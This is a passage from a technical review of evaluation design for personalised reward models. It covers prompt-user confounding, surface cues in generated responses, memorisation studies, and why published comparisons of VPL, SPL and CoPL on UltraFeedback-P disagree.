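Splits can also be combined, but this leaves less training data. If a researcher holds out 20% of prompts and 20% of user types, and every user labels every pair, then 64% of the labels are available for training and only 4% involve both a new prompt and a new type (own arithmetic). The remaining 32% involve either a new prompt or a new type, but not both. These two groups are worth reporting separately, because failing on new prompts is a different fault from failing on new types.

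None of these splits changes how response properties are correlated. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested how much this correlation matters, using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a single reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then built four training sets. Across these sets, the correlation between the two attributes, measured on the score differences within pairs, ranged from 0 to 0.9. They tested each model on new pairs, some with the same correlation as its training data and others in which the response that was better on one attribute was worse on the other.

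| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, attributes in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The four models perform almost equally well on the ordinary test but differ clearly on the conflicting pairs. Although the experiment used one reward for everybody, this difference matters for personalisation because users who follow different attributes disagree on exactly those pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole at 0.63, so training on the unfiltered data would include relatively few conflicting pairs.

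### When the prompt identifies the user

A more serious problem arises when users choose their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and tend to prefer the jargon-filled answers they receive. Other people ask simpler questions and might hate the jargon. Expertise is therefore a confounder, because it affects both the question and the preference and can create a misleading association between them. A reward model trained on this data could learn that jargon is good in answers to niche questions, and the data would contain little evidence about what a beginner asking a niche question would want.

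In a two-group benchmark, the strength of the problem can be measured by ρ, the share of examples in which the prompt is of the type that the user's group typically writes. The prompt reveals nothing about the group at ρ = 0.5 and reveals it completely at ρ = 1. On contested pairs with groups of equal size, a model that ignores the context examples but reads the responses perfectly can guess the group from the prompt and reach an accuracy of ρ. At ρ = 0.9, it scores 90% with no information specific to the user (own arithmetic). Training then does little to make the model use the user vector, which Kim and Kim suggest is one cause of posterior collapse.

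Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested confounding on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in two parts. In one part, people mostly wrote requests for assistance and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, they wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and judged which response was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels so that every pair had a judgement for both objectives, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary ρ. The experiment used six training sets of 30,000 examples, with ρ from 0.5 to 1 and the two objectives equally common.

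All three reward models in the experiment received the user's objective as an input, so they didn't have to infer it. The base model attached the objective to the numerical representation of the text. The two-headed model first built a shared representation of the text, then scored it with a separate small network for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the objective from the shared representation, and training adjusted the representation to make that prediction fail. This was meant to remove traces of the prompt's type while keeping whatever affects the reward.

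The table gives accuracy on new pairs for the base and adversarial models. In matched pairs the prompt type fits the user's objective, and in crossed pairs it does not. The two-headed model always scored between the other two.

| ρ in training | Base, matched | Base, crossed | Adversarial, matched | Adversarial, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
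| 0.9 | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As ρ rises, the models get better at matched pairs and worse at crossed ones. An ordinary random split would hide the decline on crossed pairs, because its test set has the same ρ as the training set. On that test set, the base model's accuracy would rise from about 60% at ρ = 0.5 to about 64% at ρ = 1 (own arithmetic), even though the model had become worse at predicting what a given user would want from an unusual prompt. At ρ = 1, the adversarial model would also score more than four points higher than the base model on the random split, although it is the least accurate of the three models on crossed pairs.

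A change of architecture can't make up for missing data. The adversarial model has a clear advantage on crossed pairs as long as the training data include some of them, but none when they include none. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain this through a condition called overlap. For users with objective c, every combination of relevant features in the prompt and the two responses must have some chance of appearing:

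$$0 < P(z_X, z_T, z'_T \mid c) < 1$$

z_X stands for the features of the prompt, and z_T and z′_T for those of the two responses. The condition fails at ρ = 1 because users who care about helpfulness never see a prompt designed to provoke harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient for learning the preferences but not always necessary. They also point out that real systems can't observe a user's objective directly, so a model that has to infer it from context examples might do worse than these models.

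When users are invented, a program can remove the confounding by assigning prompts at random, as PERSONA does. This is less realistic, because real people choose their topics, and a deployed model could sensibly treat a question about drug interactions as weak evidence that the person has medical training. A benchmark can keep some of this realism if it includes enough crossed examples and reports accuracy on them separately. In the HH-RLHF experiment, making 10% of the training examples crossed, or about 3,000, raised the adversarial model's accuracy on crossed pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%, and another 3,000 added only 2.4 points.

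## Surface cues in the responses

Assigning prompts at random keeps them from revealing the user, but the responses can still reveal the label. If a language model is told to write one response that pleases a persona and another that displeases it, the two instructions can leave traces in the responses' length, wording or quality. A reward model can then rely on these traces to pick the pleasing response without using any information about the user.

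### A pair that labels itself

An invented user, a nurse who has little time and doesn't eat meat, asks for a dinner idea. When told to meet the nurse's wishes, the generator writes, "Since you're short of time and don't eat meat, try a chickpea curry. Fry an onion, add a tin each of chickpeas and tomatoes, and simmer for fifteen minutes." When told to avoid them, it writes, "Roast leg of lamb is a classic dinner, and many people serve it with potatoes."

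The first response is nearly twice as long, includes cooking instructions and opens by mentioning the reader's circumstances. A generator prompted to please a lamb lover would probably write something similar, starting with "Since you love lamb". A model could then label both pairs correctly by choosing whichever response starts with "Since you", even though the two users want opposite things.

Real generated text has similar problems. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset containing sets of responses at five levels from cold to warm. The warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the sets, and averaged 7.7 words longer across all sets. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that, in preference data on mathematics, responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had about 23 times the odds of being preferred.

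Ma and colleagues looked for such traces in Personalized RewardBench, where one generator, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote both responses to each question. They trained two simple classifiers to tell responses that followed the user's rubric from responses that avoided it. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, and the other used measures such as length and punctuation. The classifiers' accuracy was between 61% and 65%, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has no exploitable stylistic shortcut.

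That conclusion is too strong. The classifiers did clearly better than chance, and they appear to have judged each response alone, while a reward model compares two. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the two responses are independent, 65% accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs (own arithmetic). Many user-blind reward models have about the same accuracy on this benchmark.

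In a second test, another language model paraphrased every response, and the accuracy of six existing reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so these models probably don't depend on the exact wording. The benchmark also has no training set from which a model could learn patterns in the generator's output.

Paraphrasing preserves differences in quality. Human raters gave responses that followed the user's rubric average helpfulness scores 0.40 to 0.67 points higher than those that didn't, although both averaged above 4 out of 5. An ordinary reward model learns to detect this kind of difference. The true gap could be smaller, because the raters could see the rubric and it may have influenced their scores.

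### What reward models memorise in human data

The most detailed evidence on how reward models use such cues comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, who studied human preferences. The formal name of their memorisation score is counterfactual memorisation (CM). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it equals

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

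The two averages are estimates from 25 training runs on PRISM and 25 on COMMUNITY, all using reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B. Each run held out whole users, so a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that person's other choices.

Training also ran for three passes to observe memorisation, even though accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. The extra passes reduced that accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results.

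To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response and added the information that came with the datasets. They then trained a small network to predict the two averages in the formula from these features, and estimated how much each group of features contributed. In the table, a larger number means a larger average contribution. The user margin is how strongly people preferred one response to the other.

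| Features | PRISM, pairs in training | PRISM, held-out pairs | COMMUNITY, pairs in training | COMMUNITY, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Identity of the responding model | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and related behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

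The models memorised easy pairs, in which users had a clear favourite. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good model would handle obvious cases with general rules and save memorisation for difficult ones. The PRISM result is partly a product of the training objective, which included the user margin. Verhoeven and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that including the margin helps with clear-cut pairs and hurts with close ones. The COMMUNITY result is more convincing because the models there never received the margin directly, although its margins are only estimates, based on prompts that several users answered.

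In PRISM, the identity of the responding model had the strongest influence, though the reward models could detect it only from the response's style. Users and reward models ranked the 21 language models similarly, so this cue was useful on average and failed mainly when a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular model.

In COMMUNITY, the reward models had particular trouble with unseen pairs from users with no education beyond secondary school. These users' English and choice of topics were similar to everyone else's, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised an artefact of recruitment, but the data can't show whether recruitment or education made the difference, because the second wave consisted almost entirely of people with this level of education.

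The models applied a simple rule about length too widely. On unseen pairs they tended to favour the longer or more complex response, and they had to memorise the exceptions. The most heavily memorised PRISM pairs included some in which the user had preferred a one-word answer. Similarly, the models readily learned that people prefer a response that does what they asked, but had to memorise cases in which someone preferred a refusal.

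Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these results are associations. They didn't edit responses to see whether the rewards changed. The individual memorisation scores are also noisy, because each pair had only five held-out runs. The features explained between about a third and 63% of the variation in the quantities they predicted.

### From people to invented users

All of this evidence comes from human choices, so applying it to synthetic benchmarks is an inference. The inference is most plausible for the identity of the responding model. If a reward model can learn the styles of 21 language models without their names, it could probably also learn the difference between text written to please a persona and text written to displease it. A recruitment wave could also have a counterpart, for example if researchers change their generation prompt halfway through and use the new version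 for only some personas.

The finding about easy pairs carries over less well. PersonalLLM has an equivalent of the user margin, because each simulated user gives both responses a numerical reward. PERSONA's label records that the rewritten answer wins, but not by how much.

A reward model's reliance on a surface cue may also be harder to detect with synthetic data than with human data. Suppose a model gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning on unseen pairs, and training on a pair raises the probability of the correct label to 95%. The memorisation score, which is the increase in that probability, is 0.15 when the longer response is correct and 0.75 when the shorter one is (own arithmetic with invented numbers). People sometimes prefer the shorter response, and the high scores on those pairs reveal the model's reliance on length. A synthetic benchmark in which the preferred response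 is always longer has no such pairs.

### Editing the surface during training

A training method can try to reduce the influence of cues already in the data. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred response in ways meant to change its surface but not its content, then checks how much the reward model's judgement changes. The edits follow fixed rules that remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, tone down confident or flattering phrases, and shorten the preferred response if it is much longer than the rejected one. At least 55% of the words or word fragments must overlap with the original. The limits are stricter for mathematics and code, where all the numbers must also be kept.

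For each pair, m is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward, and m_k is the same difference after edit k. F_k is 1 if the edit reverses the model's preference and 0 otherwise. With K usable edits, the pair's sensitivity s and its weight w in training are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(|m-m_k| + \mu F_k\big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1-s)$$

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. Take a preferred response with a reward of 2.0 and a rejected one with 0.5. If removing the bullet points lowers the first reward to 1.8, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the pair keeps 80% of its weight. If the reward drops to 0.3, the model's preference reverses and the weight falls to the minimum of 10% (own arithmetic). The model still learns from such a pair, but much less.

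Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The table compares accuracy in percent with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. RM-Bench tests whether reward models respond to substance or style. On its hard pairs, superficial cues are a poor guide to the better response.

| Benchmark | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
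| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The largest gains are on the hard pairs, but the smaller model only improves from below chance to no better than chance. When the researchers calculated the sensitivities once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below ordinary training. The untrained model had not yet developed the patterns that the scores were supposed to detect. Recalculating the sensitivities throughout training increased the computation required by 12–13%.

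Liu and colleagues point out that their edits may remove useful information or leave some of a cue behind, and that they edit only the preferred response. Personalisation adds a more basic difficulty, because length and warmth are among the preferences the model has to learn in EValueSteer. If a user prefers an answer because it is short or friendly, a reward model's judgement should change when an edit changes those qualities, yet DynaCF would reduce the weight of that pair. DynaCF would need a list of surface features that no user in the dataset cares about. It also changes only the training, so any model that had learned a cue would still score well on a test set where that cue gives away the preferred answer.

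### Matching the responses

A benchmark designer can remove many cues before anyone trains a model, for example by using responses of similar quality, as PersonalLLM does. Zollo and colleagues found that their simulated users had no uniform preference for long answers or for formatting such as bullet points.

Using several generators creates a different cue, the identity of the model that wrote each response. In the comparison with written personas, the simulated users strongly favoured four of the eight language models, so a reward model could have scored better by recognising those models' responses. PersonalLLM's own users spread their choices more evenly, but individual users could still consistently favour one generator.

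*Style over Substance* (2026) examines preferences between descriptions of emotions written by different systems. A simple word-based classifier could identify which system wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy. A rule based only on which system wrote each description scored 65.5 on a scale where guessing scores about 50, matching trained judges with 7 billion parameters. Using only the descriptions' lengths gave 56.1.

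Using one generator for both responses solves this problem, but only if it gets the same instructions each time. Personalized RewardBench and PERSONA each use one generator but give it different information for the preferred and the rejected response. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by never telling the generator who the user is. Its generator, Zephyr-7B, writes 50 varied responses to a question, and a filter keeps four that differ in content but get similar scores from a general reward model. GPT-4 then chooses between them on behalf of one of 50 famous people.

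This procedure removes the traces of a persona-specific instruction and limits differences in general quality, but it can't remove cues that have no effect on the general reward model's scores. The judge, GPT-4, may also introduce cues, for instance by choosing the more detailed answer whichever persona it is imitating. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time.

Matching length is simple and worthwhile, but it does little to remove other cues. On the length-matched pairs in *Style over Substance*, a rule based on each system's win rate still scored 64.4. The lengths also have to match within each pair. If the preferred response is 50 words longer in half of the pairs and 50 words shorter in the other half, the average lengths are equal, but a model might learn on which topics the longer response is preferred.

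### Reversing the roles

The most reliable remedy is to have users with opposite preferences label the same pair, so that each response wins for one user and loses for another. Tang and colleagues make this possible for half of their questions by using one set of responses for people who differ in, for example, diet or politics. But they don't require each response to win as often as it loses, and only that balance guarantees that a reward model can't predict the preferred response better than chance from the text alone.

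Let s be the share of a pair's labels that favour response A, and let q be the probability that a user-blind model chooses A. The model is right when both it and the user choose A, or when both choose B, so its expected accuracy on the pair is

$$qs + (1-q)(1-s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2q-1)(2s-1)$$

The last term contains everything the model can gain from the text. When the labels are balanced, s is ½ and that term is zero, so the model scores the 50% already seen for two equal groups on contested pairs, even if A is longer, better written or obviously the work of a particular generator. If three of four users prefer A, a model that always picks A scores 75%. If only one user labels the pair, as in PERSONA, a model could in principle predict every label from the text alone (own derivation).

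The nurse's dinner example needs only a small change. The generator writes a chickpea recipe and a lamb recipe without addressing the nurse or the lamb lover, and both of them label the pair. Even if the chickpea recipe is longer and better, it is the right choice for the nurse and the wrong one for the lamb lover.

The balance has to hold for each pair, or at least for each kind of pair that a model can recognise. Suppose 80% of users prefer the longer response to practical questions and 80% prefer the shorter one to personal questions. If the two kinds of question are equally common, length doesn't predict preference overall, but a user-blind model that can tell the questions apart scores 80% (own arithmetic). Both users' labels for a pair should also go in the same data split. If the nurse's label is in the training set and the lamb lover's is in the test set, a user-blind model that has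 memorised the nurse's label will get the lamb lover's wrong, and its score may drop below 50% for reasons unrelated to personalisation.

Role reversal doesn't stop a model from combining a surface cue with the context examples. If lamb recipes are always shorter than meat-free ones, the nurse's earlier choices will all be the longer response. A model could then predict every later choice correctly from length alone. To prevent this, the designer can write a long and a short version of each recipe and make the meat-free one longer in half of the pairs, so that length doesn't predict either user's choices. EValueSteer similarly pairs opposing values in both matching and different styles.

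## How design flaws change the verdict on a method

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about VPL on datasets that share the name UltraFeedback-P. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues found that VPL beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model by 24.9 percentage points on UF-P-2, where one user judges responses by helpfulness and the other by honesty. When Kim and Kim repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer language models, VPL led by 0.1 points. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, except for Llama-2, which had one run.

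| Year and language model | UF-P-2, Bradley-Terry | UF-P-2, VPL | UF-P-4, Bradley-Terry | UF-P-4, VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, GPT-2 | 49.84 | 74.75 | 53.48 | 61.49 |
| 2024, Llama-2-7B | 47.17 | 76.41 | – | – |
| 2026, Llama-3.2-3B | 62.25 | 62.37 | 57.07 | 57.03 |
| 2026, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.59 | 62.66 | 57.40 | 57.14 |

VPL's scores fell, but the change in the Bradley-Terry scores is better evidence of what happened. The Bradley-Terry model, which receives no information about the user, gained more than 12 points on UF-P-2.

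### Why a score of 62% points to a different task

In the original UF-P-2, the two users give opposite labels to every pair, so a user-blind model should score 50%. The 2024 score of 49.84% fits this, but the 2026 score of 62.25% doesn't. Kim and Kim list 6,042 evaluation samples, enough that chance would rarely move a score more than 1.3 points from 50% (own arithmetic).

Uneven groups could raise the score, but they would have to be very uneven. If the model read 77% of pairs correctly, one user would have to supply about 73% of the labels (own arithmetic). More likely, the 2026 version includes many pairs on which the users agree.

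Kim and Kim describe no filter for such pairs, and their sample counts don't fit the original filters. They list 61,678 training and evaluation samples in total for UF-P-2 and 123,356 for UF-P-4, which is exactly twice as many. One would expect this if two users labelled each pair in one version and four users labelled the same pairs in the other. The original filters left about 4,000 pairs for each of two users and 7,500 for each of four, so the four-user total was about 3.75 times the two-user total (own arithmetic). Copying examples a different number of times in each version could change that ratio, but would be unlikely to make it exactly two.

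The scores also resemble the 61.82% and 56.15% that Choi and colleagues report for their user-blind baseline. They kept the pairs on which users agreed, and built both their two-group and four-group variants from UF-P-4. If the 2026 baseline was as accurate as theirs on both agreed and disputed pairs, the users would agree on about half of the pairs (own arithmetic).

Kim and Kim have released their code and data, so anyone could check this by counting. The commands that Poddar and colleagues published for generating the original datasets don't settle the question. The command for UF-P-4 has a "-c" option that the one for UF-P-2 lacks, and the accompanying instructions don't explain it. Someone adapting these commands could easily end up with different pairs.

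### What else changed

The filter was not the only difference between the experiments.

| Setting for UF-P-2 | 2024, GPT-2 | 2024, Llama-2-7B | 2026, both Llama-3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | Contested only | Contested only | No filter described |
| Pool of context pairs | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Context examples per prediction | 8 | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Numbers in the user vector | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
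| Weight of the penalty on the vector, β | 0 | 0 | 0.000003 in the main comparison |

The Llama-2 run scored 76.41% with the same context pool, vector length and maximum number of context examples as the 2026 experiments, so none of these settings can explain the drop by itself. The remaining possible causes are the filter, the language model, the penalty and any differences in the training code.

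Adding agreed pairs explains why the user-blind score rose, but doesn't directly explain why VPL's fell. If VPL had kept its 74.75% accuracy on contested pairs, and on agreed pairs had matched the user-blind baseline's 74.52% from the study by Choi and colleagues, it would have scored about 74.6% on an even mixture (own arithmetic). It scored 62.37%, so it must have lost most of its ability to tell the users apart.

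The agreed pairs may have caused this indirectly. They let the reward decoder improve from the text alone, so it may learn to neglect the user vector. VPL's chance-level accuracy on Choi and colleagues' contested pairs fits this explanation, but their experiment changed too many other things to isolate the effect of the filter.

In a student project at the University of Hong Kong, *Personalization of Large Language Models for Diverse User Preferences*, Liu (2025) closely followed the 2024 design. The project used GPT-2, only contested pairs, a 512-number vector and eight context examples from a pool of 100. Training was unstable, and two of three runs failed to converge. Liu suspected that the two users' conflicting labels caused the instability. Adaptively sampling the training examples made training stable and much faster.

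This suggests that VPL can fail even on carefully filtered data, and that the training procedure is sometimes responsible. The three GPT-2 runs by Poddar and colleagues differed by only about two points, so they evidently didn't have this problem. The published results are not enough to determine why VPL failed in a close copy of their experiment in 2026.

### Posterior collapse and active units

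Kim and Kim attribute the failure to posterior collapse. The posterior is the distribution that the encoder produces from a user's context examples. When it collapses, it is almost the same for every user and often matches the prior, the fixed bell curve in the training penalty. The vector drawn from it is then little more than random noise, and the decoder learns not to use it.

Researchers already knew this failure from variational autoencoders, the family of models VPL is based on. Kim and Kim tested for it in VPL by replacing the user vector with random noise. This barely changed the probability that the model gave to the user's choice, which is good evidence that the decoder wasn't using the vector.

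They also counted active units, the positions in the vector whose values change noticeably from one set of context examples to another. If μ_u is the mean that the encoder outputs for position u, the count is

$$\mathrm{AU} = \#\big\{u : \mathrm{Var}(\mu_u) > \delta\big\}$$

where the variance is taken over the evaluation data and the threshold δ is 0.005. A count of zero means that no position varies by more than this small amount. The next table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.2-3B, with the percentage of active units in brackets. It also includes the new method that Kim and Kim propose, swap-guided preference learning (SPL).

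| Penalty weight β | VPL, UF-P-2 | SPL, UF-P-2 | VPL, UF-P-4 | SPL, UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 62.04 (0) | 62.59 (73) | 56.91 (0) | 61.52 (77) |
| 0.000003 | 62.37 (88) | 63.28 (93) | 57.03 (0) | 61.56 (82) |
| 0.00003 | 62.29 (14) | 62.69 (70) | 57.00 (0) | 61.62 (77) |

VPL had no active units on UF-P-4 at any of the three penalty weights, and the same was true of the 8-billion-parameter model. When Kim and Kim supplied only two to four context examples, about 31% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was 56.92%, compared with 56.94% for Bradley-Terry.

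The UF-P-2 results are more surprising. In the middle row, VPL beat the user-blind baseline by only 0.12 points, even though about 900 of the vector's 1,024 numbers were active. Active numbers aren't necessarily useful, because the count shows that the encoder's output varies but not why. The output might, for instance, depend on the topics of the context examples and carry no information about which responses the user chose.

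The count can also miss useful information. Suppose a position has a mean of 0.05 for one group and −0.05 for another of equal size. Its variance is 0.0025, which is below the threshold. But if the noise around each mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, a decoder could tell the groups apart almost perfectly (own arithmetic). The noise-replacement test is more informative because it measures whether the vector affects predictions.

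The effect of β, the penalty's weight, also makes it unlikely that the penalty alone caused the collapse. The penalty pulls the posterior towards the prior, so weakening it should make collapse less likely. But on UF-P-2, the weakest penalty left no units active, while one ten times as strong left 88% active. The larger Llama model showed a similar jump, from zero to 91%. Kim and Kim did not report a run with β at zero, the value Poddar and colleagues had used.

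### Swap-guided preference learning

SPL is based on a simple observation. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all of a user's context examples creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. If the encoder gives both users the same vector, it has ignored their choices. SPL therefore adds a loss that encourages the encoder to treat them as mirror images:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

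Here μ is the vector of means from the encoder, and ℓ is the vector of log-variances, which express its uncertainty. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore lowest when the two users have opposite means and matching patterns of uncertainty. The constant η, set to 0.1, makes the means count for more than the log-variances.

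SPL changes two other parts of VPL. It applies a series of transformations to turn the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution, which can have several peaks. Its decoder then uses the user vector to rescale and shift the numerical form of each response, whereas VPL attaches the vector to it.

With the larger Llama model, SPL scored 63.71% on UF-P-2 and 62.21% on UF-P-4. Its lead over Bradley-Terry was about one point on UF-P-2 and between 4.5 and 4.8 points on UF-P-4, depending on the language model. The UF-P-4 lead is far too large for sampling error to explain. The one-point lead is less certain, because a score based on 6,042 samples has a standard error of about 0.6 points (own arithmetic). The paper reports much smaller deviations, but these reflect only differences between training runs.

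SPL's imaginary opposite user suits a two-group benchmark unusually well. In the original UF-P-2, swapping the helpfulness user's choices produces exactly the honesty user's choices, so the method's assumption is true by construction. UF-P-4 has four users who partly agree, so the opposite of one user usually matches no other user in the dataset. SPL's larger gain on UF-P-4 is therefore reassuring, since it can't depend on such a match.

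It is less clear which part of SPL improves accuracy. Removing only the swap loss lowered accuracy on UF-P-4 from 61.56% to 58.53% with the smaller Llama model, but only from 62.21% to 62.08% with the larger one. Adding only the swap loss to VPL with the smaller model made 46% of the units active but raised accuracy by just half a percentage point, to 57.56%. So activating the user vector isn't enough, and the model also has to learn to use it.

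### Inflated gains

The 24.9-point gain from 2024 is a fair measure of VPL's performance on contested pairs but a poor estimate of its gain on an ordinary collection of responses, because only about 6% of the original UltraFeedback pairs passed the filter. If VPL gained 24.9 points on those pairs and nothing on the rest, its average gain over the whole collection would be about 1.6 points (own arithmetic). In a dataset where half the pairs were contested, the average gain would be about 12.5 points.

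The filter is still a good way to find out whether a model can personalise. A small gain on unfiltered data could mean that the model personalises badly, or that it personalises well but few pairs call for it. Readers can tell these apart only if researchers report accuracy separately for contested and agreed pairs, as Choi and colleagues did.

### Unstable rankings and low ceilings

Choi and colleagues compared more methods than the other studies. Besides VPL and their own CoPL, they included PAL, which places users among a few prototypes, and I2E, which learns a vector for each known user. A variant, I2E-proxy, builds each user's vector from ten shared ones. The table gives their results with the larger language model, Gemma-7B, for users who appeared in training.

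| Method | Two groups, exactly 8 labels | Two groups, 8 on average | Four groups, exactly 16 labels | Four groups, 16 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind baseline | 61.96 | 61.96 | 56.80 | 56.80 |
| I2E | 62.10 | 61.43 | 57.90 | 58.50 |
| I2E-proxy | 62.03 | 62.27 | 57.54 | 58.12 |
| VPL | 62.39 | 62.59 | 58.87 | 57.55 |
| PAL | 62.59 | 62.47 | 57.17 | 56.27 |
| CoPL | 63.90 | 63.48 | 62.90 | 61.93 |
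| One model per true group | 66.80 | 66.80 | 62.17 | 62.17 |

CoPL clearly leads the personalised methods in every column, but the order of the others changes between columns, so these datasets can't be used to rank them reliably. PAL comes second in the first column and falls below the user-blind baseline in the last. In the four-group variant, VPL beats I2E when every user has exactly 16 labels and loses to it when the number varies around that average. This reversal may be due to chance, because VPL's accuracy varied by about a point between training runs in the last column.

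One reason is the small gap between the baseline and the best achievable score. With two groups, separate models for each true group, which don't have to infer anything about the user, beat the user-blind baseline by only 4.8 points, or 2.7 with the smaller Gemma-2B. A method that captured half of that 2.7-point gap would gain about 1.4 points (own arithmetic), which is easy to miss or mistake for noise.

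These separate models don't give a strict upper limit, since CoPL slightly outperforms them in one of the four-group columns. Each learns only from its own group's labels, while CoPL can use all groups' labels to learn how to process the responses. The separate models are still a useful reference point. Kim and Kim's comparison lacks one, so readers can't tell whether SPL's one-point gain on UF-P-2 is a tenth of the possible gain or most of it.

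Choi and colleagues suggest that their separate models scored poorly because small language models miss subtle differences in style. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which VPL reached 74.75% on contested pairs with GPT-2, a much smaller model. Random labels on tied pairs may explain the low scores better. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which a user's scores were tied, but neither of the later papers describes how it handled ties. If a model predicted 77% of the other pairs correctly and the dataset gave ties random labels, ties would need to make up 46% of the labels to produce the 64.53% that the separate models scored with Gemma-2B (own arithmetic). This is only a possibility, but an unreported labelling rule of this kind could lower every method's score.

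### Explanations without a test

The three later studies explain VPL's poor results differently. Choi and colleagues point to its failure to use the relationships between users with similar choices, Kim and Kim to ambiguous feedback and an overly capable decoder, and Liu to conflicts between users during training. Each study presents a remedy that works better than VPL. These results show that the data contain usable information about the users, but not why VPL failed to find it, especially when a remedy changes several things at once.

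Blaming the dataset would be just as premature, because neither Choi and colleagues nor Kim and Kim report running VPL with their own code and language models on contested pairs only. If VPL's performance recovered in such a run, the added agreed pairs would be the likely cause of its earlier failure. If it failed again, the cause would have to be the language model or the training.

Some experiments change one design choice and hold the rest fixed. One compares even and uneven label counts in CoPL's datasets. In another, Kim and Kim reduced the number of context examples on UF-P-4 from the usual maximum of eight to between two and four. This seemingly minor change cut SPL's lead over Bradley-Terry from 4.5 points to 1.2.

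Flipping 25% of the preference pairs in UF-P-4 changed the accuracy of both SPL and VPL by less than 0.2 points. The test labels were presumably left clean, because flipping a quarter of them too would have reduced a score of 61.56% to 55.8% even with the same predictions (own arithmetic).

None of the studies discussed here changes only the filter or only the pool of context pairs. Choi and colleagues doubled the labels per user when they went from two groups to four, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Kim and Kim's two versions come closer to a controlled comparison of the number of users, if both use the same pool of pairs. In their results, going from two users to four lowered the user-blind score by about five points and more than quadrupled SPL's lead, while VPL stayed level with the baseline.

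## Comparing synthetic with human disagreement

The comparisons of VPL with its rivals have so far used invented users, and the designer controls how often and how neatly they disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the same methods on two synthetic datasets and a human one in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. The synthetic datasets are P-SOUPS, with six users, and PersonalLLM, with eight reward models that each act as a user. The human one, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts with two summaries each. Dong and colleagues used the labels of the five annotators who had judged the most pairs.

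### Four measures

Dong and colleagues describe each dataset with four measures:

- Disagreement between users is the share of contested pairs. They also count highly contested pairs, on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority.
- Consistency within a user is how reliably someone makes the same choice at different times and in similar situations.
- Minority users are people for whom the majority's choice is right less than half the time.
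- Room for personalisation is the gap between a user-blind model's accuracy and the consistency of individual users, since no model can predict choices that people make at random.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | How often the majority is right for each user | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 1 |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 1 |
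| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |

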